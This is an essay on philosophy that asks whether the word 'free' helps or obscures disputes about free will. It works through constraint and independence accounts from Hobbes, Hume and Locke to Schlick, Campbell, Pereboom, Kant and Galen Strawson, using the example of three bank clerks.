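# Whether the Word "Free" Helps or Obscures Disputes about Free Will

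## What disputes about free will are about

"Free will" is the traditional name for the kind of control over one's actions that seems to make a person answerable for them. Philosophers since Plato and Aristotle have argued about what this control consists in, whether human beings have it, and whether anyone needs it to be morally responsible, that is, open to justified praise or blame. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002), nearly every major figure in Western philosophy discussed the subject. Many of them disagreed about what the word "free" means as well as about who is free, and it is often hard to tell which of the two a dispute is about.

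### Determinism and the main positions

Disputes about free will usually arise from determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix a single future. Carl Hoefer's *Causal Determinism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of Ted, who goes to the fridge for a beer when the football starts because he is a bit thirsty and remembers enjoying other Saturdays this way. Nobody finds this kind of causation alarming, since thirst and a pleasant memory seem like good reasons to get a beer. Determinism is a much stronger claim, because if it is true, the state of the whole world in 1900, together with the laws of nature, entails that Ted goes to the fridge.

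Hoefer distinguishes determinism from fatalism and predictability, which people often confuse with it. Fatalism is the view that certain events will happen no matter what anyone does. Determinism does not imply this, because in a deterministic world people's actions are among the causes of what happens next. Nor does determinism imply that anyone could predict the future, since a world might run on strict laws even if no finite creature inside it could work out what came next. Hoefer reports no agreement on whether determinism is true, or even on whether anyone could find out. So most of the argument about free will is about what would follow for us if determinism were true.

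Compatibilism is the view that free will can exist even if determinism is true. It appeals to people because the ordinary contrast between acting freely and not seems to have nothing to do with physics. In *Luck Swallows Everything*, Galen Strawson (1998) puts the compatibilist's case by pointing out that the reader is not being held at gunpoint, drugged, chained or controlled by a hypnotist, and asking what more he could want. The view also has a practical attraction, since determinism may be true for all anyone knows and a compatibilist does not have to worry about it.

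Incompatibilism is the view that free will cannot exist if determinism is true. Its appeal comes from the thought that, in a deterministic world, causes from before a person's birth settled everything she would ever do, which makes it hard to see how any of it was up to her.

Incompatibilists divide over whether we have free will. Libertarians (unrelated to the political view) hold that we do, and that determinism is therefore false. The view's appeal comes from the experience of choosing. Strawson describes someone outside a shop on the evening of a holiday with one ten-pound note. There is one cake left inside, and a charity collector is shaking a tin on the steps. It seems perfectly clear to her that what she does next is up to her, whether or not she believes in determinism.

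Free-will sceptics hold that nobody has free will, at least of the kind that would make people deserve blame. They argue that people act as they do because of the way they are, that nobody made himself from scratch, and that randomness in the brain would not make people free. Some sceptics are determinists, but they need not be. The older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* distinguishes "hard determinists", who reject free will because they accept determinism, from "hard incompatibilists", who reject it whether determinism is true or false. It also allows for incompatibilists who take no stand on whether we are free.

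All of these definitions contain the phrase "free will". If compatibilists and incompatibilists mean the same thing by it, one side is wrong about whether free will is possible in a deterministic world. If they mean different things, both could be right.

### Three bank clerks

In a hypothetical world where determinism is true, three bank clerks each remove the money from a cash drawer. The threatened clerk hands it to a robber who is pointing a loaded gun at her head. The compulsive clerk resolves to leave the money alone but steals it because of an irresistible urge. The willing clerk wants the money, thinks about it for a while, and takes it. If he had decided against taking it, he would have left it there.

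The cases resemble those in *Freedom and Necessity* (1954), where the English philosopher A. J. Ayer compared a man with a pistol at his head, a kleptomaniac and an ordinary thief. The threatened clerk is also a common example in law. A criminal-law textbook in the Open Textbooks for Hong Kong collection describes a bank teller who technically embezzles the money she gives a robber but can plead duress because she reasonably feared that he would kill her.

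Suppose everyone in the dispute knows all the facts about the three thefts, including their causal histories back to before the clerks were born. They know that one clerk stole at gunpoint, that another had resolved not to steal but failed, and that the third stole willingly but would have kept such a resolution after making one. Which of the three acted freely?

Ayer counted only the willing clerk as free. He held that a caused action can still be free, and that it is unfree only when it has a special sort of cause, such as another person's threat or a neurosis that produces the action whatever the person decides. He anticipated the objection that if the ordinary thief's choice was also caused, the thief is no freer than the kleptomaniac. He replied that the two cases differ in just the ways he had described, and that the word "free" marks those differences.

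The biologist Jerry Coyne argues that everything is coerced. In *Does "free will" comprise the things you do that aren't coerced?* (2023), a post on his website Why Evolution Is True, he wrote that a person's neurons, themselves the product of genes and environment, "leave you no room to do other than what you did." On this view, a threat at gunpoint is one more cause, different from the others mainly in being more conspicuous.

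A third verdict is that both the threatened clerk and the willing clerk were free. Strawson gives the reasoning on behalf of compatibilists, using the example of pilots of hijacked aeroplanes. The pilots usually stay calm, weigh the hijackers' demands and decide to comply, though they could have refused. Their options are terrible, but all circumstances limit a person's options somehow, and only panic, an uncontrollable impulse or literal physical force takes away the choice. Coyne makes a related point with an old Jack Benny routine, which is funny only because Benny has something to think about. A robber demands his money or his life, gets no reply and asks again, and Benny says he is thinking it over.

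These people agree about every threat, wish and cause, and they do not obviously disagree about what to do with the threatened clerk. Someone who says she was not free will excuse her, and someone who says she was free, because she chose, will still excuse her because almost anyone would have chosen the same. In her case it is hard to see what the word "free" adds, and the textbook's reasoning about duress relies only on the gun and the reasonable fear.

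The case of the willing clerk is different because the disagreement about him has consequences. Ayer thinks that saying "he acted freely" allows us to hold him responsible, while a sceptic who calls him unfree usually means, among other things, that he does not deserve to suffer for what he did. They may also disagree about whether he could have left the money alone, given that his world had only one possible future. So "the willing clerk was free" may mean that nobody forced him, that he could have done otherwise, or that he deserves blame, and a person could accept one of these claims and reject the others.

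A libertarian should agree with Coyne that none of the clerks was free, because their world is by stipulation deterministic. But libertarians and sceptics disagree about us. The libertarian thinks that we do not live in a deterministic world and that we have a power the clerks lack, while the sceptic thinks that nobody has this power anywhere. Choosing words more carefully will not settle that disagreement, whatever one concludes about Ayer and Coyne. This counts against the hope of the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume that the long controversy is at bottom a verbal dispute, one that arises wholly because the parties disagree about what a word means.

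Another kind of disagreement fits neither description very well. Julian Baggini, writing in The Philosophers' Magazine, imagines two people who describe human freedom in the same sentence, as nothing more than the capacity to choose and act on one's settled beliefs and desires. One says it calmly, and the other says it an octave higher, in disbelief, so that "nothing more" becomes a complaint. Baggini calls this "the problem of intonation". The two agree about what we have, and presumably about what the words mean, but disagree about whether it is enough.

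### Locke's objection to the phrase "free will"

People have long been suspicious of the vocabulary of the free will dispute. In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), Book II, Chapter XXI, John Locke hoped to end the dispute by showing that "is the will free?" is not a proper question.

Locke defines a person as free with respect to an action so far as he has the power to do it or not do it, according to what his own mind chooses. A tennis ball is not free, because it has no thoughts and chooses nothing. A man who falls into the water when a bridge breaks under him would prefer not to fall, but he is not free either, because his falling does not depend on his preference. In another example, a man is carried, while asleep, into a room with someone he longs to see, and is locked in. He wakes, is delighted, and stays willingly, yet he is not free to leave. Doing what one wants is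 therefore not enough for liberty in Locke's sense, which also requires the power not to do it.

Locke argues that the will, like freedom, is a power. It is the mind's power to direct its own thoughts and the body's movements. Asking whether the will is free therefore means asking whether one power has another, which he compares to asking whether someone's sleep is swift or his virtue square. He holds that powers belong to agents, so the proper question is "whether a man be free."

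Samuel Rickless (2023), in *Locke on Free Will and Epistemic Responsibility*, finds a slip in Locke's argument. Locke says that powers belong only to agents, but he opens the same chapter with the power of fire to melt gold, and fire is not an agent. Rickless thinks that Locke's considered principle is that powers belong only to substances, meaning things that exist in their own right. On that principle, the will still cannot have powers of its own, because it is a power and not a substance. But elsewhere in the *Essay* Locke dismisses the doctrine of substance as too obscure to decide philosophical questions. His conclusion is thus less secure than his comparison with asking whether virtue is square suggests. A reader who distrusts the metaphysics can still accept the weaker claim that the will is not a separate agent inside a person, which somebody could confine or release.

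Locke's criticism of the phrase "free will" is less decisive than he hoped, because one can still ask whether a person is free to will one thing or another. Locke thought this question absurd. He says it amounts to asking whether a man can will what he wills, and that anyone who takes it seriously must suppose a second will behind the first, a third behind the second, and so on without end. Immanuel Kant and the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid did take it seriously. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents their objection, freedom requires both that a person would have acted differently if he had willed differently and that he could have willed differently. An earlier entry in the encyclopedia notes that virtually no one doubts that people will to do things, and that the debate is over whether those willings are free. Read this way, "free will" is a clumsy but mostly harmless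 shorthand for "free willing".

Locke believed that we can usually suspend a desire, holding off from acting on it while we consider whether acting would be good for us. He says that people call this power free will, "as I think improperly". Rickless takes him to mean that this power is the liberty they care about, and should care about.

On Locke's definition, the willing clerk is free and the compulsive clerk is not, because the compulsive clerk's resolutions have no effect on what his hands do. Oddly, the threatened clerk is also free, because she could have refused if she had so willed, just as Locke's man on a cliff is at liberty to leap twenty yards down into the sea. Ayer would have rejected that verdict. Replacing "her will" with "she" does not bring Locke and Ayer any closer, because they disagree about the word "free".

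Later writers have mostly set aside the noun "will". Strawson opens *Free will* (2011), in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, by saying that its title is the conventional name of a topic "best discussed without reference to the will". In *Free Will and Moral Responsibility* (2025), Peter van Inwagen mentions the puzzle of what "will" adds to the phrase but doesn't pursue it, because his complaint applies equally to "free action" and "free decision".

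The word "free" may name something that all sides of these disputes need to discuss and could not easily identify without it. Or it may hide which of several things they are arguing about, so that one person claims that people can act without being threatened while another denies that anyone can act independently of their past.

Van Inwagen advises dropping the term "free will" ("I say, don't use it") and asking instead what people are able to do and whether anything is ever their fault. Baggini was attracted to that advice but kept the term, partly because people who stopped using it would seem to be denying that we have free will. A middle course is to use "free" only after saying what one means by it. By van Inwagen's account, philosophers did much the same in the 1960s, when "she did it freely" was short for "she did it and could have done otherwise".

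## Freedom as the absence of external constraint

On the constraint account of freedom, a person acts freely when no external obstacle, threat or compulsion keeps her from doing what she wants. Ayer relied on this account when he called the willing clerk free because nobody and nothing had forced him to steal. Philosophers have recommended the account since the seventeenth century, often promising that it would end the dispute about free will. They have since had to add to their list of constraints, and the longer list is harder to defend as a definition.

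### Hobbes and Bramhall

In 1645 Thomas Hobbes and John Bramhall, the Bishop of Derry, debated liberty and necessity before the Marquis of Newcastle. According to the preface to the fourth volume of *The Works of the Most Reverend Father in God, John Bramhall*, the bishop then put his case in writing for the marquis to pass on. Hobbes wrote a reply and asked that it stay private, because he thought discussing the question would hurt most people's piety, but it appeared in print in 1654. According to Pomona College's *Bramhall and Hobbes on Free Will* (2025), Bramhall was a libertarian, while Hobbes could not imagine anything happening without a cause and thought that causes make their effects necessary.

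Bramhall held that a free agent can still refrain from acting when everything needed for the action is present. Hobbes called this a contradiction. He argued that the action must then follow, because if it did not, something needed would be missing. He reasoned the same way about a throw of the dice that comes up double one, where the position of the hand, the force of the throw and the shape of the table make that result necessary.

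In Hobbes's argument, "everything needed" may mean everything without which the action could not happen, and all of that could be present without guaranteeing the action. Bramhall thought free choices were like this. Hobbes gets his contradiction only by assuming that the things needed include whatever would guarantee the action, which is the point in dispute.

Hobbes defines liberty as "the absence of all the impediments to action" that do not belong to the agent's own nature. Water has the liberty to run down a river bed, and the banks take away its liberty to spread sideways. It cannot run uphill either, but we say that it lacks the power to do so, not the liberty. Similarly, a man in bonds lacks the liberty to walk, while a lame man lacks the power. *The social & political ideas of some great thinkers* quotes the shorter version in *Leviathan* (1651), the absence of "external Impediments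 of motion", which Hobbes also applied to animals and lifeless things. Gonville & Caius College's *Philosophy in exile* concludes that, on this account, falling water is free in just the way that a person may be, and calls the account hard to accept.

On this definition all three bank clerks had liberty. Nothing held the willing clerk back. The threatened clerk was not "free from compulsion" in Hobbes's sense, because she acted from fear, but no external impediment stood in her way, and he thought that someone who must surrender or die still chooses between the two. He added that other passions sometimes move people as forcibly as fear. The compulsive clerk had liberty because his urge was inside him. Hobbes took the will to be the last desire before the action, so a man who resolves not to steal and then steals has done what he willed.

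Bramhall denied that children and madmen act freely, even though they do what they want, because he reserved the word "free" for deliberate and rational choice. Hobbes offered no proof of his own definition beyond asking readers to consider what they mean when they call an agent free. He was sure that anyone who did this would agree with him, but Bramhall had presumably done it and still disagreed.

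### Hume's claim that everyone already agrees

A century later, in Section VIII of *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), Hume similarly defined liberty as a power of acting or not acting as the will determines, so that we may stay still or move as we choose. He said that everyone agrees people have this liberty unless they are prisoners in chains, and that there is therefore nothing to dispute.

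Hume also claimed that everybody believes human actions are necessary, whatever they say. By "necessity" he meant only that events of one kind regularly follow events of another, and that we infer the one from the other. A prince who imposes a tax expects his subjects to pay it, and a man who orders his dinner expects his servants to obey. Hume concluded that all people have always accepted both liberty and necessity, and that "the whole controversy has hitherto turned merely upon words". He thought people believe they disagree because they imagine a stronger tie between physical causes and their effects, feel no such tie between their own motives and actions, and infer that their actions are exempt from necessity.

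Hume showed at most that everyone believes in liberty as he defined it. Bramhall could have agreed, since he never denied that a man who is not in chains can move if he chooses. But Bramhall thought freedom required a further power, and agreeing on Hume's kind of liberty doesn't settle whether people have that power.

Hume also argued that the further power is not worth wanting. If an action did not come from anything in a person's character, it would reveal nothing about her, and she would be no more accountable for it than for an accident. He thought this is why we blame people less for hasty acts, which reveal less of their character, and forgive them when they repent, which shows that their character has changed. The argument is serious, but it concerns what responsibility requires, and Hume would hardly have needed it if the controversy were merely about words.

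### Schlick's argument

Moritz Schlick was a leading figure in the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists who thought many traditional philosophical questions rested on misuse of language. He thought Hume had settled the question of free will. In "When Is a Man Responsible?", a chapter of *Problems of Ethics* (1930 in German, 1939 in English), he called it one of the greatest scandals of philosophy that people were still devoting paper and ink to it. The website The Information Philosopher contrasts this with the view of the American philosopher John Searle, who thought it a scandal that philosophers had made so little progress on the question.

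Schlick said that he would only repeat what others had put better. He credited Hume in particular, and *A Forgotten Source for Moritz Schlick's Problems of Ethics* (2025) adds the philosopher Alois Riehl. The argument he wanted to defeat, in the paraphrase of Sofia Bonicalzi (2024), in *Free Will: A Pseudo-Problem?*, is that if everything follows unchanging laws, my decisions follow from my character and motives, neither of which I control, and so I am not responsible for them. His answer goes roughly like this:

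1. A legislature makes laws to tell people what to do, and threatens those whose desires run the other way. Scientists state laws of nature to describe what happens.
2. To compel someone is to make her act against her desires.
3. A description cannot oppose anyone's desires. Psychological laws describe how desires arise and lead to action, so they do not force people to desire one thing or another.
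4. An action can therefore have causes, and fall under laws of nature, without any compulsion.
5. The only freedom that moral responsibility requires is freedom from compulsion.
6. Determinism is therefore no threat to responsibility, and the traditional problem of free will is a pseudo-problem.

Schlick thought that the laws of psychology do not compel people to act, just as the laws of astronomy do not compel the planets to move. In his view, calling a law of nature necessary means only that it has no exceptions. He also warned against looking for freedom in quantum mechanics, then a new theory. He thought gaps in causation would make behaviour harder to predict but would not remove any compulsion, because causation is not compulsion.

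The difference between two sorts of law does not establish that responsibility requires only freedom from compulsion, so Schlick supports that claim separately with a theory of responsibility. He says we ask who is responsible in order to know whom to punish or reward, and that punishment is meant to educate by giving the wrongdoer and other people motives to behave differently. The responsible person is the one whose motives we need to influence. A great-grandparent who passed on a bad temper is not responsible, partly because nobody can measure his contribution and partly because we can no longer influence him. Punishing someone has no point if something other than her own motives produced the act, and compulsion is the case where this happens. On this view, to decide whether she had the freedom that responsibility requires, we need to know only whether anyone compelled her.

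On this theory, responsibility depends on causes, since threats and rewards work only by causing people to act differently. The question "have we free will?" becomes "can we do what we want?", and the answer is sometimes yes and sometimes no.

### Why causes feel like compulsion

If Schlick is right that causes do not compel, we need to explain why so many people feel threatened by them. Ayer blamed early experiences of pushing and striking, and a habit of picturing every cause as one person exercising authority over another. These lead us to imagine "an unhappy effect trying vainly to escape" from its cause. Ayer said that events of one kind simply occur when events of another kind do, and that the rest is metaphor.

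Jenann Ismael (2007) argues in *Freedom, Compulsion, and Causation* that people get their idea of a cause from experiences such as throwing a ball and feeling force pass from the hand into it. When they learn that the laws of physics are deterministic, she says, they imagine the same sort of force pushing them from the beginning of the universe.

Ismael argues that nothing in physics matches the picture of the past pushing us around. The basic laws are equations that relate the state of the whole world at one time to its state at another. In Newton's physics, later states fix earlier ones as strictly as earlier states fix later ones, yet few people feel that the future forces them to act. Bertrand Russell inferred that the notion of cause was a relic that survived, like the monarchy, because people wrongly supposed it did no harm.

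Ismael thinks that we cannot drop the concept of causation, because we need it for deciding what to do. Smoking causes both bad breath and cancer, so people with bad breath get cancer more often, but curing their breath will not protect them. Causal knowledge goes beyond such correlations and includes what would happen if somebody changed one thing, cutting it off from its past causes. Philosophers call such a change an intervention. Scientists can intervene on a system by treating everything else as outside it, but nothing is outside the universe as a whole, so there are no interventions at that scale.

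A person deciding what to do can treat her own choices as interventions. Ismael imagines someone in a video arcade, idly resting a hand on a console, who realises that her fidgeting is moving things on the screen. She experiments with the knobs and pedals, and soon feels that she is in the game, making things happen. Ismael suggests that our sense of making our arms move develops in the same way. We decide to raise an arm, watch it go up, and repeat this so often that it seems to *have* to go up. The feeling of necessity comes from this loop of acting and observing, and she thinks we have no good reason to suppose that the events themselves push or pull one another.

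This is good support for Schlick's claim that an action can have causes without compulsion. If there is no push in the laws of motion, the compulsion in a bank robbery must consist in something else, such as the robber's threat and the clerk's fear. But an incompatibilist can accept that the laws don't push us and still object, because she worries that the past settles what even a willing clerk does. She might even grant that the future fixes the past just as strictly, but point out that we cannot do anything about the past. Ismael does not claim to answer this objection. Her paper is about the fear of compulsion, which she distinguishes from questions about how much control our decisions have.

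### What the account gets right

If "constraint" includes threats, the constraint account distinguishes the threatened clerk from the willing one using facts that the police could establish. It also fits the ordinary use of the phrase "of her own free will". A solicitor who asks whether an elderly client is changing her will of her own free will wants to know whether relatives are bullying her, and an answer about the laws of physics would be irrelevant.

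Ayer thought that this fit with ordinary usage was essential. Some philosophers had reconciled freedom with determinism by defining freedom as the consciousness of necessity. Ayer objected that they had changed the meaning of the word, which he compared to proving that horses have wings by using "horse" to mean "sparrow". As the word is ordinarily used, a prisoner is not free just because he knows he is imprisoned.

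The account also explains why we treat the clerks as we do, if Schlick is right about the purpose of blame. Prison might well deter the willing clerk. Punishing the threatened clerk would be pointless, because the behaviour that needs changing is the robber's. Schlick thought we are reluctant to punish the mentally ill for a similar reason, since threats and promises would not change what they do. The same would presumably apply to the compulsive clerk.

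### Campbell's reply to Schlick

The best-known reply to Schlick is *Is Free Will A Pseudo-Problem?* by the libertarian C. A. Campbell (1951). Campbell accepts the distinction between laws that prescribe and laws that describe, but denies that confusing them gives rise to the problem. He argues that people think responsibility requires a break in the chain of causes because they believe that without one nobody could ever have acted otherwise, and that it makes no sense to blame a person for what he could not help. One can believe this without confusing the two kinds of law. Kant had earlier called the attempt to rest responsibility on a freedom like Hume's a wretched subterfuge.

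Campbell then tests Schlick's theory of responsibility against people's actual judgements. Nobody holds a dog morally responsible for stealing its master's lunch, though a scolding would improve its future motives. Historians blame the dead, although nobody can influence their motives. People make allowances for a criminal with a terrible upbringing, although his motives may be as open to influence as anyone else's. And a sincere but muddled man might make great sacrifices to do what he believes is his duty, and endanger the public. We might think it right to restrain him, which would count as punishment in Schlick's sense, without thinking him wicked.

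Bonicalzi thinks that the example of the dead relies on too literal a reading of Schlick. On his view, she says, it is enough that punishment could in principle have worked on a person's motives, just as the Vienna Circle asked whether anyone could in principle verify a statement. Campbell had considered this reply and answered that the theory gets its whole point from our interest in controlling future conduct. He seems to be right. If blame matters because it changes what people do, it is hard to see why we should care that it could once have changed someone who died two thousand years ago.

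The dog example is less damaging. Campbell says we excuse the dog because we think of its action as a mere link in a chain of causes. But we may excuse it because it cannot understand that taking the chops is wrong. A compatibilist can require such understanding for responsibility, and determinism does not take it away from adults. So the example counts against Schlick's theory of blame but not against compatibilism.

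Campbell relies most on the example of the bad upbringing. If we blame a man less because his childhood made it very difficult for him to behave decently, then we ought not to blame him at all if it made decent behaviour impossible. Campbell thinks determinism would make every alternative impossible for everyone. A compatibilist can reply that difficulty depends on how much effort an action takes and how strong the temptation is. It would have taken the willing clerk no great effort to leave the money alone, and determinism would not make him more tempted. On this reply, the impossibility that determinism brings is not an extreme degree of difficulty, and need not excuse anyone. Campbell would insist that the clerk still could not choose otherwise, and he spends much of the rest of the paper denying that "he could have acted otherwise" means only that he would have done so if he had chosen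 to.

Campbell also admits that people who have not thought about science or theology tend to consider only material obstacles, such as a broken leg. He does not count this in Schlick's favour, because a philosopher whose analysis agrees with uneducated opinion has "better cause for uneasiness than for self-congratulation". This dismissal is in tension with his appeal to how people ordinarily judge, and Bonicalzi notes that surveys have since cast doubt on how libertarian ordinary opinion is.

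His suspicion about Schlick's motives is harder to dismiss. He thinks many philosophers are so sure that nobody has a freedom exempt from causes, and so unwilling to give up responsibility, that they decide in advance that responsibility cannot require such freedom. This would not show they are wrong, but they ought to work out what responsibility requires before deciding whether anyone meets the requirement.

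Schlick may have given up more than he noticed. He thought it barbaric to make someone suffer for having made others suffer, and so rejected the idea that wrongdoers deserve pain for its own sake. Many free-will sceptics say the same. Bonicalzi points out that two of them, Gregg Caruso and Derk Pereboom, also defend a forward-looking justification of punishment. Schlick could agree with them about what to do with the willing clerk, and why, and still insist that the clerk acted freely. It is fair to ask whether his kind of responsibility is the kind that people were worried about, and his claim that causes do not compel doesn't answer that question.

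### Constraints inside the person

The compulsive clerk makes the word "external" a problem. Nobody threatens him and no door blocks his way, but he seems about as unfree as anyone could be. Ayer therefore counted as constraints both inner causes such as kleptomania and the habit of obeying someone else so completely that one no longer considers whether to obey.

Ayer's test is whether a person's own deliberation has any effect on what she does. It works well for phobias, as when a woman decides to fly to her sister's wedding but turns back at the gate in terror. It also works for addicts who resolve to stop and can't. But another addict may decide every evening, after some reflection, that he will stop tomorrow. He passes the test because his deliberation affects what he does, although one might think that the addiction influences his deliberation.

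Harry Frankfurt suggested a different test in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). People have desires about their own desires, so an addict may want a drug but wish that this desire did not move him to act. Frankfurt thought that such an addict lacks freedom of the will when he takes the drug, because he acts on a desire he does not want to act on. Hobbes, by contrast, thought that a person's will is simply the last desire in deliberation.

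Ayer's test for kleptomania does not explain why a clerk threatened with a pistol is compelled, because she deliberates normally and hands over the money as a result. Ayer applies a second, unrelated test to her. He says that the robber compels her because he makes every alternative worse, and that she escapes blame if no reasonable person would be expected to choose otherwise. Not all philosophers accept that the clerk is compelled. *Compelled to Choose* describes a disagreement between André Gombay, who thought (at least as his opponent reports him) that people under duress have no choice but to obey, and Storrs McCall, who held that genuine compulsion requires either physical coercion or a mental pathology, which implies that the clerk was not compelled.

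The phrase "no reasonable person would be expected to choose otherwise" also brings in a moral standard. Suppose the robber had no gun, and threatened to scratch the clerk's car unless she emptied the drawer. She might be just as determined to save the car as another clerk would be to save her life, but most people would say she should have refused. Both threats work by making refusal harmful to the clerk. We treat them differently because we think it fair to ask someone to put up with a scratched car to protect the bank's money, but unfair to ask them to die for it. So we have to decide what we may ask of people before we can decide whether a threat excuses them.

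### Manipulated wishes

Someone might also interfere with a person by causing her wishes. In a lecture on freedom of the will that Bonicalzi quotes, Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined that a man in the room below could make him walk wherever the man liked by turning a crank. If asked whether he was free, Wittgenstein would say that of course he was. He thought this was not far from real cases, such as a man who can make people choose the card he wants. Everyone would say both that the people chose freely and that the man made them choose that card.

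Pereboom used cases like these to argue against compatibilism in *Living Without Free Will* (2001). Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons in four stories. In each, he wants to kill her, the desire is not irresistible, the act is in character, and he would have held back if he had seen strong enough reasons to.

1. Neuroscientists control his reasoning directly, using a radio-like technology.
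2. Neuroscientists programmed him at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly much of the time, and have left him alone since.
3. His family and community trained him to reason this way, when he was too young to resist.
4. He grew up in the ordinary way, in a world where determinism is true.

Pereboom expects the reader to agree that Plum is not responsible in the first story. He then argues that each story resembles the next in everything that matters, so Plum is not responsible in the fourth either. He says the best explanation of all four verdicts is that causes beyond Plum's control determined what he did. Under the constraint account, as Hobbes or Hume stated it, Plum is free in every story because he does what he wants without obstruction.

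The obvious repair is to count manipulation by other people as a constraint. Compatibilists have some reason to think that other people make a difference. Daniel Dennett, quoted by Bonicalzi, wrote that "a jail without a jailer is not a jail". Schlick could add that the neuroscientists' motives are the ones that need changing. But Pereboom replaces the neuroscientists with a machine that came together by accident and has the same effect on Plum. Nobody is manipulating Plum in this version, yet he seems no more to blame than before.

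Another compatibilist, Michael McKenna, accepts that the four stories are alike but reasons from the fourth to the first in *A Hard-line Reply to Pereboom's Four-Case Manipulation Argument* (2008). He argues that nobody should begin by assuming that an ordinary person in a deterministic world is not responsible, since that is what the parties disagree about. If it is an open question whether Plum is responsible in the fourth story, and the stories do not differ in any relevant way, it is also open in the first. This position is consistent, but it means giving up the confident verdict that manipulation excuses, and that verdict was one reason to think freedom has something to do with constraint.

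Plum may also not count as an agent at all under direct control, which would separate the first story from the others. Pereboom tried to block this reply in a later version (2014), where the neuroscientists only press a button just before Plum starts to reason. Either way, the second story is harder for the constraint account, because nobody is interfering with Plum when he acts.

### What is left of the definition

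Once compatibilists count threats, compulsive urges and perhaps manipulation as constraints, they no longer have a simple definition like Hobbes's. In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), P. F. Strawson wrote that some of them mean by freedom "nothing but the absence of certain conditions" that would make blame or punishment inappropriate. His examples are compulsion by another person, innate incapacity, insanity and milder psychological disorders, and circumstances in which any other choice would be morally inadmissible or too much to expect of anyone. He adds that these compatibilists must also include excuses that are not exactly limitations of freedom.

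A list like this is useful, and courts work with something similar. But it makes "she acted freely" mean roughly that none of the usual excuses applies. Ayer wanted to say that we may hold the willing clerk responsible *because* he acted freely. If we decide who acted freely partly by using our views about who may be blamed, the clerk's acting freely does little to explain why we may hold him responsible.

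The explanation would have to come from something the items on the list have in common. Schlick proposed that blame does no good in any of these cases, but Campbell's examples show that we sometimes blame people even where it does no good. Ayer's proposal, that the person's deliberation makes no difference, does not cover the clerk at gunpoint.

An incompatibilist can accept every excuse on the list and add that a person is also excused if causes from before her birth settled what she did. Hobbes could have rejected this excuse because such causes are not external impediments. A compatibilist who already accepts some inner causes as excuses needs a further reason to reject it. If she thinks the neuroscientists' programming excuses Plum, she has to explain why the willing clerk's genes and upbringing do not excuse him.

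## Freedom as independence from earlier causes

On the independence account, a person is free only if her choices are in some way independent of earlier causes. Anyone who excuses Professor Plum in all four stories can use this account to explain why. The account's defenders have to say how much independence freedom requires.

### How much independence

On the mildest version, a free choice is one that earlier causes do not settle. Mark Balaguer (2025), in *Sapolsky-Freedom and Libertarian-Freedom*, calls this L-freedom, for "libertarian". A person is L-free if at least some of her decisions meet these conditions:

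1. Earlier events and the laws of nature did not necessitate the decision.
2. The decision was not random, in the sense that she was its source or controlled which option she took.
3. The second condition holds at least partly because the first does.

The last condition excludes people whose decisions involve a little randomness that makes no difference. If someone would be just as much the author of her decisions in a deterministic world, her freedom is not the libertarian kind.

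On a more demanding version, a free person must be the ultimate source of her choices. Earlier causes may influence her, but only through traits she is responsible for. The libertarian Robert Kane thinks some people meet this condition, and Galen Strawson thinks nobody could.

The most demanding version requires that nothing outside a person's control influence her choice. Balaguer attributes this view to the Stanford biologist Robert Sapolsky, whose book *Determined* (2023) argues that nobody has free will. Balaguer defines a person as "Sapolsky-free" if, in at least some of her decisions, no event in the history of the universe causally influenced which option she took.

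Suppose a bank clerk leaves the money in the drawer, partly because her mother taught her not to steal. She may be L-free if the teaching influenced her decision without settling it. To be the ultimate source of her honesty, she would also have to be responsible for having taken the lesson to heart. She is not Sapolsky-free, because the lesson affected her decision.

### Kant's turnspit

Kant gave the classic reason for wanting independence from earlier causes. He argued, as Derk Pereboom explains in *Kant on Free Will*, that the past is no longer in anyone's control, so if my actions follow necessarily from the past, I am not free when I act. (Van Inwagen's "consequence argument" is a modern relative.) Followers of Hume say that an action can still be free if its causes lie inside the person. Kant replied that a turnspit, a mechanical device for roasting meat, also moves by itself once wound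 up. The causes of its motion are inside it, but nobody thinks this gives it a freedom that matters to morality.

A compatibilist can point out that a turnspit does not respond to reasons. The willing clerk might put the money back if he noticed a camera, while the turnspit would keep turning after the meat had burned. This difference is real and may be enough for some kinds of responsibility. But Kant's complaint is about where the process began, and the clerk's ability to notice cameras also came from outside him. The turnspit illustrates this worry but does not prove that responsibility requires more than the clerk has.

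Kant called the missing power transcendental freedom, "the power of beginning a state of itself", with no earlier cause that determines it. He distinguished this power from both chance and the ability to do otherwise. The Roman poet Lucretius had located freedom in small, unpredictable swerves of atoms, but Kant thought uncaused events of this sort would leave people subject to "blind chance". In Kant's view, God can do only what is best, yet is free because nothing earlier in time determines what he does. So independence from the past and the ability to do otherwise are separate ideas, although libertarians often want both.

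Kant also believed that every event in nature, including every human action, has causes that determine it. To make room for freedom, he distinguished between things as they appear to us and things as they are in themselves. A theft, as it appears to us, follows from the thief's character and circumstances, and someone who knew enough about these could have predicted it. The same theft may also originate in the thief as he is in himself. Kant did not claim to know that people have this power to originate actions, only that the idea contains no contradiction and does not conflict with natural science. He concluded that we may believe in it for its practical benefits.

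Pereboom doubts that the absence of a contradiction is enough for belief. The idea that creatures from another planet will enslave humanity within a year is not contradictory, but he cannot believe it either. If the thief as he appears and the thief in himself are the same person, natural causes beyond his control both do and do not determine him to steal. If they are two different things, every free choice of the hidden self has to match exactly what natural causes would have produced anyway, though one would expect some mismatches in the long run. Pereboom considers a theological solution, in which God creates only those free creatures whose choices will fit the natural order. Someone might accept Kant's complaint about the turnspit and still find this too much to believe.

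### The regress argument

Galen Strawson (1994), in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, argues that nobody can have the independence that true responsibility requires, and that this is so whether or not determinism is true. His "Basic Argument" runs roughly as follows:

1. When a person acts for a reason, what she does depends on what she is like mentally, including her desires and values.
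2. To be truly responsible for what she does, she must therefore be truly responsible for what she is like, at least in some mental respects.
3. To be responsible for that, she must have consciously chosen to be that way and succeeded in making herself so.
4. She could not have made this choice without already having some preferences or values to guide it.
5. To be responsible for the choice, she must be responsible for those earlier preferences too, so she must have chosen them in the light of still earlier ones.
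6. She would have to complete an infinite series of choices, which is impossible.
7. So nobody is truly responsible for anything she does.

Strawson accepts that people can change. A man with a bad temper may decide to control it and succeed. But whether he tries and how well he does depend on what he was already like as a result of heredity and early experience. If chance also played a part, he was not responsible for that either.

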